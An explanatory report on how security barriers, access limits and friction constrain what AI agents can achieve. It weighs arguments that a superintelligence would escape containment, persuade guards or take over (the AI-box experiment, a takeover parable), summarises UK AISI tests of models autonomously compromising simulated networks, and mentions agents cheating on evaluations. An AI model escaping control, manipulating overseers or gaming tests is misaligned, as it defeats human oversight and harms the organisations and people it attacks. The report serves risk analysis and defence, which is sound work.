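# How security barriers and real-world friction limit what AI systems can accomplish

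## What an AI system needs besides intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, search for information, operate other programs and increasingly pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. What they accomplish depends partly on how well they reason and partly on the obstacles they face. Some obstacles are security barriers, which people build on purpose, such as passwords, network defences, locked rooms and rules that require a second signature. Others are friction, meaning delay, cost and unreliability that nobody intended as a defence. For example, an experiment may take weeks, or a chip order may arrive late. Plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on estimates of how much these obstacles limit it, and the estimates differ widely. Some researchers think that enough intelligence overcomes every barrier, while others think that restricting what a system can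 reach is the best safeguard available.

A small example introduces the distinctions behind the disagreement. A company keeps the design of an unreleased product in a file on a server. The server releases the file only to six named engineers, and only when they log in from the company's network. A competitor instructs an AI agent to get a copy.

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight". The model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers usually charge by the token, so a token count gives a rough idea of how much computing a task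 has used. Ordinary software passes the model's output to the tools and feeds the results back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an agent's memory, resources and freedom to act depend on this whole system and cannot be determined from the model alone.

### What it takes to get one file

The agent needs skill, knowledge of the target, a connection, permission or a flaw, computing time, and freedom from interruption.

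By intelligence, people usually mean skill. The model gives the agent the skills it needs to plan, write working code, understand error messages and change course when a step fails.

A model comes with only some of the knowledge it needs about a target. The agent has to find out which machine holds the file, what software runs there and who may open the file, a stage of an attack that security specialists call reconnaissance. Some of this information is public, and a more intelligent agent will infer more from it. But no amount of reasoning will reveal the name an engineer gave a folder last Tuesday. The agent has to look for it or be told. The name is outside the agent's accessible knowledge, which *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines as what a system can read under its initial access, before it runs any experiments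 or takes any action that expands its permissions.

A connection is a path through which the agent's actions can reach the server. The agent may not have one, either because the company's network accepts no outside traffic or because the agent is running in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes making a similar restriction the default. An agent could reach a destination only after a trusted authority granted it access for a particular kind of data and a particular purpose, and the agent could not grant itself that access. This scheme restricts only agents whose operators adopt it. A competitor who wants the file is unlikely to adopt it, so the company has to block the path itself.

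Once connected, the agent needs either the permissions of an engineer's account or a flaw that lets it in without them. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Skill matters a great deal because a better agent finds flaws that a worse one misses, but even a very skilled agent can find only flaws that exist and are within its reach. Luuk argues that a superintelligent system would not necessarily find a way in. To bypass security quickly, it must find a suitable flaw, have the information and range of actions needed to exploit it, and finish before the defenders respond. The attacker's intelligence does not determine whether a given company's systems allow all of this.

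An AI system also needs computing time, which somebody has to pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "inference-time scaling" for improving a system's abilities by giving it more computing while it works on a problem. A system's abilities therefore depend partly on its budget, and an agent with a small budget may stop a search early that it would have completed with a large one.

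The agent also has to keep running until the copy is complete. The company's staff may notice the login and close the account. The firm that hosts the model may stop the run, or the server may go down for maintenance. Sienicki and Sienicki call this continuity persistence and treat it as a product of ordinary design choices such as memory and scheduled execution. A system can therefore persist without wanting to survive, and being more intelligent does not guarantee that it will.

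Skill supplies the first item and helps with most of the rest. A more skilled agent makes better guesses from limited information, uses fewer tokens and attracts less notice. Skill does not provide a network path, create a flaw where none exists, or cover the agent's expenses. A skilled enough agent would sometimes acquire what it lacks, for example by earning money or persuading an employee to help. But each acquisition is a further task with similar requirements, so this works only if the chain of tasks ends in one the agent can already do.

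### Capability, access and outcome

A system's *capability* is what it could do if it had the access, resources and time that the task needs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word in nearly the same way, for the behaviours that a system can perform under ideal conditions, and warns that its abilities under realistic conditions may be very different. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates a related philosophical distinction with an example from baseball. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, which can be true even while Jian is asleep. The specific claim "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" also requires Jian to be awake and holding a bat. Similarly, it is much harder to establish that an agent can get a particular file from a company's servers tonight than to establish the generic claim that it can break into company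 servers.

*Access* is the set of actions that a system can carry out with the permissions, tools and connections it has. The idea comes from Luuk, who calls it "control" and defines it as the set of actions that are "permitted and executable" by the system, given its current permissions, available tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. Luuk bases a formula and simulations on this definition. This report uses "access" instead because most writing on AI safety uses "control" for something that people have over the machine. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. The word "capability" can also cause confusion, because in network security it means a grant of permission. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* uses it in that sense, and this report treats such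 a grant as part of access.

Both halves of Luuk's definition, technical means and permission, matter because an agent can have one without the other. It may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish any, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which gives this example, calls the technical means "affordances" and treats them separately from permissions because an operator can restrict either one.

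Luuk counts hacking as a way of enlarging control, along with privilege escalation, which means gaining rights on a computer beyond those its owner granted. But if an agent gets in through a zero-day, the company has not permitted anything. The definition is therefore consistent only if "permitted" means that the machinery lets the action through, whatever the company's rules are. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise note that a system's technical access may exceed what anyone has authorised. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that possessing a tool does not give an agent the authority to use it, and that telling a model to behave as a research analyst does not create an enforceable limit on what it does. A prohibition that exists only in the agent's instructions may well change its behaviour, but it does not change its access.

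Access therefore changes over time. Suppose the competitor's agent finds a flaw in a less guarded machine on the company's network. It still lacks the file, but it now has a new connection and can read more documents, either of which may help it reach the server. People also expand an agent's access, often for good reasons. An operator might give a useful agent more tools, or let it open cloud computing accounts through which it can allocate itself more resources. The company can also reduce access by closing an account or applying the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the rights its task requires. A list of what an agent could do on its first day is therefore weak evidence of what it can do a month later, unless someone has kept enforcing the limits.

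An *outcome* is what happens in the world, such as whether the competitor obtains the file. In a January 2024 paper from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Sharkey and colleagues trace a chain from a system's capabilities and tendencies, through the affordances available to it, to its behaviour and finally to its effects. Each link can fail separately. A highly capable agent with no connection cannot obtain the file, while a mediocre one that an administrator has logged in by mistake can copy it with a single command. A system that only produces text can still bring about an outcome if a person acts on what it wrote, so a conversation with an employee is a form of access.

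These distinctions affect how much a test result proves. Many tests of hacking ability take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. An agent that takes a file from an unmonitored range has demonstrated a capability, but it might not be able to take the same file from a company with alert staff. Failure is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have lacked skill or the designers may have withheld a tool that a real attacker would have had. The only way to tell which is to check the details of the set-up.

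Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same distinction central to an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They separate capability from power, "the ability to modify one's environment", and accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They hope to prevent capability from turning into dangerous amounts of power. As they describe the rival view, its supporters are pessimistic about preventing this and so concentrate on giving powerful systems safe goals. Both camps can accept the distinction, but they disagree about whether anyone can stop capability from turning into power, which depends on the barriers.

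### Hard limits, costs and delays

A barrier is anything that makes it harder for an AI system to achieve an outcome, whether or not anyone built it to do that. Barriers work in three distinct ways.

Some limits are hard limits, which come from mathematics or physics and cannot be removed by any amount of skill. For example, no signal travels faster than light. If the company's server is on the far side of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, a message and its reply take at least 0.13 seconds. The agent can then complete no more than seven or eight exchanges a second if each message depends on the last reply, and a faster model does not raise that number. But seven exchanges a second are plenty for stealing a file. A hard limit protects the file only if the theft requires the specific thing that the limit rules out.

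Other barriers make an action expensive but not impossible. Suppose the agent needs an average of 200 attempts to get into the server, and each attempt uses $50 of computing. The theft then costs $10,000, so a competitor who values the design at $5,000 will not attempt it.

The third kind imposes a delay. The company might require a second engineer to approve every download of the file, and that engineer might have gone home until nine the next morning.

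A single barrier can have more than one of these effects. A login page that locks for an hour after five wrong passwords delays each batch of guesses, and over a long search those delays add to the resources required. Even a firm refusal from the second engineer in effect adds work rather than setting a hard limit, since the agent could still succeed by finding another person, another route or a flaw in the approval system.

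Hard limits stay fixed, but a barrier that works by making an attack expensive can weaken over time. In the example, if the price of running the model falls to a tenth, the attack costs $1,000 and becomes worthwhile for the competitor, even though the server's security hasn't changed. A more skilful model also lowers the cost because it needs fewer attempts. A company that relies on expense to deter attackers therefore has to keep re-estimating what an attack would cost. Some costs, such as bribing an engineer or renting an office next door, stay the same. Cheaper models also help defenders, who can use them to find and fix flaws first. The outcome depends on the relative advantage of the two sides, which Bengio and colleagues call the offence-defence balance. When it shifts towards defenders, attacks become more expensive or less consequential.

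A delay usually helps only if someone uses the time to intervene. If the second engineer arrives at nine and approves the request without reading it, the agent gets the file some hours late and the company has gained nothing. But if a security team sees the request at midnight and closes the account, the same delay has protected the file. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide and then intervene. They observe that late or unreliable detection can leave an otherwise effective mechanism unused. They add that the sequence can be shorter. An automatic limit can suspend an account on a warning sign, before anyone has understood the problem. Occasionally a delay is enough without any intervention, because what the barrier protects loses its value. If the company puts the product on sale on Friday, it only has to keep the agent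 out until then.

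## The case for assuming that no barrier will hold

The company with the unreleased design could list the barriers around its file and estimate what each would cost an attacker. Some researchers put little trust in such estimates once the attacker is much more intelligent than the people who built the barriers. They advise planners to assume that every barrier will fail. Their argument has four premises:

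1. An AI system can become far more capable than any human.
2. Every complex system contains a flaw that leads to decisive authority over it.
3. A system that capable will find the flaw, or will persuade somebody to let it in.
4. It will finish before anyone reacts.

An early and influential source is a 2006 draft chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed several of the same ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about minds far more capable than human ones.

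The premises concern only what such a system could do, not what it would want to do. Yudkowsky insists on this distinction. He mocks people who reason that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes.

### Far beyond human ability

Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate intelligence because they compare humans only with one another. On a scale that starts with the amoeba, the whole range from "village idiot" to Einstein is a small dot, and he sees no reason why progress in AI should stop inside the dot. He also argues that physics permits a brain that works a million times faster than a human one, because signals in the human brain travel at 150 metres a second at most, about half a millionth of the speed of light. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds.

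Games provide the best evidence that machines can pass through the range of human ability quickly. *The Problem* recounts that AI went within a year from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and took three days to surpass every human player. But a game gives a program millions of easy-to-run practice rounds and an unambiguous winner, and many real tasks offer neither.

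A larger gap separates being more intelligent from being more powerful. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly expanded set of mental abilities, which suggests that a further expansion would have similarly large effects. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by pointing out that a gun may seem to beat intelligence, but humans needed intelligence to invent guns. That is a good reply, but inventing the gun took a civilisation thousands of years, so the example does not settle how much power a very intelligent newcomer would have in its first week.

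### Chess with missing pieces

Chess lets us ask how far superior skill can make up for inferior resources. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind unveiled AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in under a day without studying any human games. It lost only 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, the champion chess engine of the time. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. One estimate puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500, while a typical grandmaster's is about 2,500. The formula gives AlphaZero 0.997 points per game, so the grandmaster could hope for roughly one draw in 160 games.

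Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster known for his work on the value of chess pieces, estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. At that rate, starting without its queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, to 1,500. Its grandmaster opponent would then be 1,000 points ahead and should win almost every game.

This result is calculated rather than observed in games, and it probably underrates the engine. Ratings earned in even games may not carry over to lopsided ones, where an engine can steer toward complicated positions in which a human is likely to go wrong. Developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have trained versions for handicap games, and these have beaten grandmasters at fast time limits after starting a knight down. So skill can make up for a good deal of missing material, but not all of it. An engine left with only its king can never win, because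 a lone king cannot give checkmate.

Comparing a company's security barriers to pieces removed from a chess engine's side makes the company look safer than it is. Skill seems to matter more in games with more options. A careful child can draw with a perfect player at noughts and crosses, but an ordinary adult has no chance against a chess engine. Breaking into a company offers more options than any board game. An attacker can also gain new resources. A chess engine without a queen can get one only by moving a pawn across the board, whereas an AI agent might earn money, open accounts or recruit people. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about early humans, who had no useful claws or teeth: "We invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves."

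The example therefore shows that superhuman skill doesn't always win, but it gives no reason to think any particular barrier is big enough. The handicap needed depends on the opponent, and people have to find it by testing.

### A flaw in every system

Luuk's next premise, the "Universal Exploitability Premise," is that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to mission-critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. The history of software lends this some support, since people keep finding serious flaws in carefully built systems. Even a mathematical proof of security may cover less than it seems to. For example, an encryption method that is secure on paper can still leak its secrets when it runs on a real chip, because the proof didn't account for the chip's timing.

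Luuk replies that a fast break-in needs a usable flaw, the means to exploit it and enough time, and any of these can be missing. The company's server may have a flaw that exposes only the canteen menu. Another flaw may expose the design file but be reachable only from a machine that the agent cannot contact. A third may be serious and reachable but take three weeks to exploit, by which time one of the company's weekly updates may have fixed it. Even if every system has a flaw, it does not follow that this agent can use one against this system this week.

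A simple model shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that the server's software has *N* flaws and that each has an independent probability *p* of giving the agent a usable route to the file. The probability of at least one route is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 1,000 flaws and a 1% chance for each, a route almost certainly exists. If isolation and prompt updates reduce the chance for each flaw to 0.01%, the probability that any route exists falls below 10%. If the company instead removes most of the software and leaves 50 flaws at 1% each, the figure is about 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

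More skill raises *p*, since a better attacker finds uses for flaws that a worse one would dismiss. The model also overestimates the defender's security because it treats each flaw separately. Attackers combine several weak flaws into one strong route, and Yudkowsky's chapter presents such chaining as the general way a superintelligence would gain power, with another path available whenever one is blocked.

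The premise becomes much more plausible if the attacker doesn't care which system it enters. In an online discussion of whether a superintelligence could guess a stranger's password on the first try, one participant recalled ever trying to guess only about ten passwords and getting two right the first time. A single guess would fail against most people's passwords, but an attacker who needs only one careless administrator anywhere in the world has far better odds than one who needs a specific administrator at a specific company.

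Some engineers reject the premise that no barrier will hold. A commenter on *the primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk* considers unhackable computing systems "quite possible" and sees a formally verified kernel, an operating system core mathematically proved correct, as a solid first step. The commenter expects that an operating system built this way could resist even the successors of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, except where the hardware is flawed. That exception matters because every program runs on hardware. Even so, by the commenter's account, a system would disprove the premise if it were complex enough to be useful and small enough at its core for someone to prove it sound.

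### Finding the flaw, or finding a person

Part of the case for expecting a superintelligence to find a usable flaw, if one exists, is that defenders can too easily imagine an adversary who gives up. *AI safety mindset* describes a programmer who invents a weak cipher, looks at its scrambled output and feels safe, having imagined an adversary who sees random-looking bits and stops trying. Someone can just as easily picture an AI on a disconnected server, note that it has no robot arms and conclude that it is helpless. Yudkowsky instead asked what he would do if he were trapped on that server and did not give up. This is the idea behind the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays the confined AI and tries, through text alone, to persuade another person to release it.

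The role-play is good for finding attacks that a designer has overlooked. It is weaker evidence about what would happen at a well-run company, because it lets a single guard release the agent. Luuk's main concern is how quickly persuasion turns into mission-critical authority. An agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once will defeat a badly designed system sooner. But if two people must check the release request separately, and one of them uses a channel that the agent cannot reach, persuading the other is not enough.

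The premise also rests on the claim that a superintelligence might need very little information. According to Luuk, Bostrom argues that it could infer a great deal from little evidence, or even from pure reasoning, so keeping it ignorant is an unreliable safeguard. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a parable in which humanity stands for the AI and slow, not very bright aliens stand for its makers. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and a humanity with many Einsteins spends decades working out the physics of the world that sent the message. Humans learn the aliens' psychology, break into their computer network and trick one of them into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by post, which gives humanity working machines in the aliens' world. The aliens lose control of their world three days after they begin talking to humanity, which is half a billion years for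 the humans.

The parable corrects the common mistake of assuming that, because there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data, the limit must be close to what a clever human manages. But the story assumes most of what a defender would dispute. The aliens' network falls to "trivial cracking", the laboratories fill every order, and nobody is watching. Inference itself also has limits, since one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities.

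### Before anyone reacts

Bostrom, quoted by Luuk, defines a "fast takeoff" as one that takes minutes, hours or days. The usual reason to expect one is self-improvement. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements to make, and would quickly surpass human intelligence.

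Yudkowsky's chapter compares this process to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Whether the reaction grew or faded depended on how many further fissions each fission caused on average. At an average of 0.9994, a reaction fades to a quarter of one per cent of its original size after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.0006 it grows about 400-fold. The builders added material slowly and steadily until one more layer pushed the average above 1. In the same way, decades of slow progress in AI research would not prove that an AI capable of improving itself will also improve slowly.

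The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that AI research has a threshold for one, or where that threshold lies. Improving an AI system may also require ordering parts and waiting for test results, whereas a chain reaction continues without such delays.

The speed of takeoff is also different from the speed of a break-in. A system could become superintelligent overnight and still have to wait a week for the only person who can open a vault, while an ordinary program can empty a badly guarded bank account in a second. Luuk accepts that some purely digital actions happen too fast for anyone to stop, such as machine-speed financial transfers and changes to cloud systems by someone with valid credentials. The attacker may lose that advantage if an action needs separate approval or the defences respond automatically. The premise is therefore most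 believable where everything the attacker needs is already online and nothing has to wait for a person or a laboratory. Yudkowsky's route from superintelligence to fast physical manufacturing, which he presents as imagined, takes about a week.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true of the same system at the same time (Luuk uses a chain of six conditions). The evidence is stronger for the first premise than for the other three, which depend heavily on the target.

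### A rule for designers

A planner can doubt every one of these premises and still have good reason to act as if they were true. Yudkowsky (2001) explains why in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, using the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Their figures differ by a factor of twenty, but neither is mistaken, because each has chosen the error that does less harm instead of trying to predict the traffic.

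The security version of the engineer's rule is the worst-case assumption, which treats an opponent as able to do anything nobody has proved impossible. This is standard practice because an attacker needs only one unblocked route, so the defender has to block them all, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Yudkowsky applied the rule mainly to an AI system's goals and much less to the barriers around it. He argued that if a system would do harm when given unlimited power, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets that power. A system that would stay benevolent with unlimited power will probably also run traffic lights safely, but running traffic lights safely is little evidence of how a system would behave with unlimited power. The rule is a demanding but meaningful test of goals. It needs more care when applied to barriers, because none could stop an opponent with unlimited power,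 and an open door and a bank vault would get the same score. Security engineers therefore usually specify what the opponent can do. For example, they might assume that the attacker knows all the software and controls one employee's account, and then ask which protections would still work.

The rule can also demand too much. Yudkowsky himself warns that engineers can make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible.

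### A forecast needs evidence

The claim that an advanced AI will get through a particular barrier is a prediction, and caution is not evidence for it. Yudkowsky openly makes such predictions too. In 2001 he wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff partly because that was the conservative assumption, but also because he thought it the most likely outcome. These claims are separate, so someone could show that the prediction was wrong without refuting the rule that designers should assume no barrier will hold.

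In one online exchange, a writer with a background in computational physics argued that a superintelligence would face tasks too large for any realistic amount of computing. One was guessing a password on the first attempt from a chat log alone. Another was planning a simultaneous attack on all of humanity that was certain to succeed, which the writer thought would require predicting far too much about human bodies and their surroundings. A commenter replied that the password task was hard mostly because of the condition "using my chatlog alone", and that a real attacker would look for a flaw in the computer instead. The commenter argued that proving a task intractable under a restricted model shows only that the AI must step outside that model, so one should consider "the widest possible threat model".

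This is sound advice for someone designing a defence. A proof that nobody can guess the password doesn't protect a computer that stores the password in a readable file. But the commenter used it to forecast what a superintelligent adversary would do, and the same argument could be used to defend any forecast, however absurd, against any evidence. The physicist answered with a parody in which somebody claims that an AI in a box could kill everyone within a minute with a burst of gamma rays. When a critic shows that the plan is physically absurd, the first person replies that the AI is much smarter than the critic and would think of something else.

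The physicist's argument has the opposite weakness. If one plan is intractable, that plan is less worrying, but this is weak evidence about other plans. Several commenters proposed cruder ones that would need much less computing.

### What goes wrong when people confuse the two

The most damaging confusion is to treat the worst case as the expected case, assume that every barrier is certain to fall, and conclude that spending on security is pointless. Luuk agrees that if everything were exploitable, restricting an AI system's access would ultimately be futile, and the only remaining option would be alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that people can live with.

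Estimating probabilities can show that a barrier is worth buying even if it sometimes fails. Suppose that losing the design would cost the company $10 million, and that a $1 million barrier reduces the chance of losing it this year from 60% to 20%. The barrier reduces the expected loss by $4 million, well above its price. A manager who treats the worst-case assumption as a forecast puts the chance of loss at 100% with or without the barrier, and so refuses to pay. This leaves the company with no protection against the attackers it will actually face, most of whom are far from superintelligent.

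Governments have drawn the opposite conclusion from AI progress. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) discusses a statement on frontier AI by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Security professionals have been giving all of the alliance's advice for years, some of it at a US congressional hearing in 1998. The alliance concedes that the advice is not new, only more urgent. The recommended measures may not stop the newest models, but many organisations have yet to adopt them, and weak attackers can exploit the resulting gaps as easily as strong ones.

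The opposite mistake is to build only for the expected attacker. A company might test its sandbox against the best agent available, see it fail to escape and declare the sandbox secure. But the test only helps predict what that agent could do with the same tools and budget. The company will probably still be using the sandbox when a better agent arrives, so it should design for an opponent stronger than any it has tested, just as the engineer designs for trucks that may never come.

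## How well network defences stop AI attackers

The company can consult a fair amount of test evidence about its network defences. These are the logins, software updates, internal partitions and alarms that keep an outsider from moving freely through an organisation's computers. Until April 2026, no AI model had got all the way through even the undefended practice network that British government testers used. By November, two models were getting through a far better protected one in every run they finished, typically for a few hundred dollars. But no security team was watching that network, and much of the case for network defences now depends on having one.

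### The arithmetic of a long attack

An intruder seldom reaches a well-protected file in one step. They have to get onto a machine, find out what it connects to, gain more access rights and move to a better-placed machine, perhaps many times. Defenders therefore use several layers of protection. A layer can block a step, but it also helps if it only makes the step harder or gives someone a chance to notice the intrusion.

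If an attack takes 32 steps, an agent completes each one with probability *r*, and a single failure ends the attempt, then the attack succeeds with probability *r*^32. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 72% of the time. This improvement would look modest on a test of single steps, but it makes the whole attack about twenty times as likely to succeed. A network that an attacker can only breach through a long chain of steps can therefore look safe through several generations of models and then suddenly become vulnerable.

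An attacker whose failures go unnoticed can also start again. Fifty tries raise the less reliable agent's chance of success from 3% to about 83%. Repeating single steps takes even less effort. Two independent tries at each step raise the agent's reliability per step from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the whole chain to 72%, without starting over.

Alarms greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each failed try has a 20% chance of getting the attacker caught and permanently shut out, the overall chance of success is *s*/(*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the chance that one try succeeds. For the 90% agent this is about 15%, however long it keeps trying, so even an alarm that misses four out of five failed tries stops this agent most of the time.

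The same alarm rarely stops the 99% agent, which succeeds about 93% of the time because it seldom fails a step and so seldom sets off the alarm. To stop such an agent, defenders have to detect its successful steps. If every step, successful or not, carried a 5% chance of detection and prompt shutdown, the agent's chance of success on a single try would fall from 72% to 14%.

These figures are based on the unrealistic assumptions that all steps are equally hard and that each attempt is independent of the others. An agent that fails because it lacks the right idea may fail the same way fifty times, and one very hard step can protect a file better than thirty easy ones.

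### Two undefended networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack unaided. For its first two, AISI had experts arrange machines and weaknesses into a chain that starts when the attacker is already on the network. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalised for setting off alerts, so every attempt in effect went unnoticed.

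One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had initial access, and expected it to do better with more tokens.

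A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were equally hard, those results would imply reliabilities of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step, so two percentage points were enough to double the success rate. Chance could account for a good part of the gap, with only ten attempts each. (GPT-5.5 had scored 2 out of 10 in earlier results, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported.)

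The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps and valves. It has only 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but AI models took longer to beat it. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the parts that imitate ordinary office IT, not on the industrial equipment. The newer version got through in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a success rate of about 84% per step, so the steps were much harder than those in the longer range. Because the improvement came from a later version of the same model, a company that reassesses its defences only when a developer announces a new model could miss such a change.

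AISI also runs shorter exercises that each test a single skill. It rates each exercise by the time a human expert would need. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

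It is hard to say how far they beat them, because the exercises had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. The expert times are also uncertain, because AISI timed real people on over a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest. The estimated doubling time does not depend much on any single model from before Mythos, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

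Agents sometimes earn these scores in ways the testers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the log of an agent's actions before treating a solved exercise as evidence of skill.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which it tested in November 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles the network around the unreleased design fairly closely. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Nobody planted a route to the target, and according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the review found no complete route either.

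AISI's test network had the defences of a careful organisation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists single sign-on, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on the machines. An agent began with a network connection and no login. It had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without hints from AISI.

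AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Press accounts differ on how long this took. The Jakarta Post gave just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was its fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* distinguishes that run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, from the median run, which took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the median cost of a break-in fell by about 60% between the two models.

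GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have a perfect record over twelve runs about one time in twenty. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because another try costs $168.

The added defences completely stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest AI attackers of the summer. The model had posted the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The defences were security controls that any well-run company could install, but the model's successor got past them in the autumn.

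The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the services they met, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour. Experts designed this network and other experts reviewed it, yet the models found a way through that nobody had planned. This gives some support to the premise that every complex system contains a usable flaw, though one small network cannot prove it.

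### How much to discount the result

The most awkward caveat is that AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting point without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what happens once an intruder has a connection to the internal network, but little about how well the outermost layer of defence works.

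It is unclear how much to discount the result for this. An attacker who first had to gain that foothold would need to complete more steps, and those steps could be hard. But intruders often get inside real organisations by deceiving an employee or using a stolen login. The error is also realistic, since a specialist firm and a national security agency helped design the network and nobody noticed this serious mistake before the test. AISI plans to fix the error, strengthen the isolation between parts of the network, and test starting points both outside and inside it.

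Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not run well on the range's simulated machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Either the feature or the updates might have blocked the route the models took, though an agent that designs its own experiments might then have found another.

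The network was also small. It had no cloud services, so the models did not face cloud-based security tools that would have hindered them. But it also had no real employees to deceive, and none of the forgotten old machines found in real companies that could have given the models a starting point. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the range may be more secure than many live networks.

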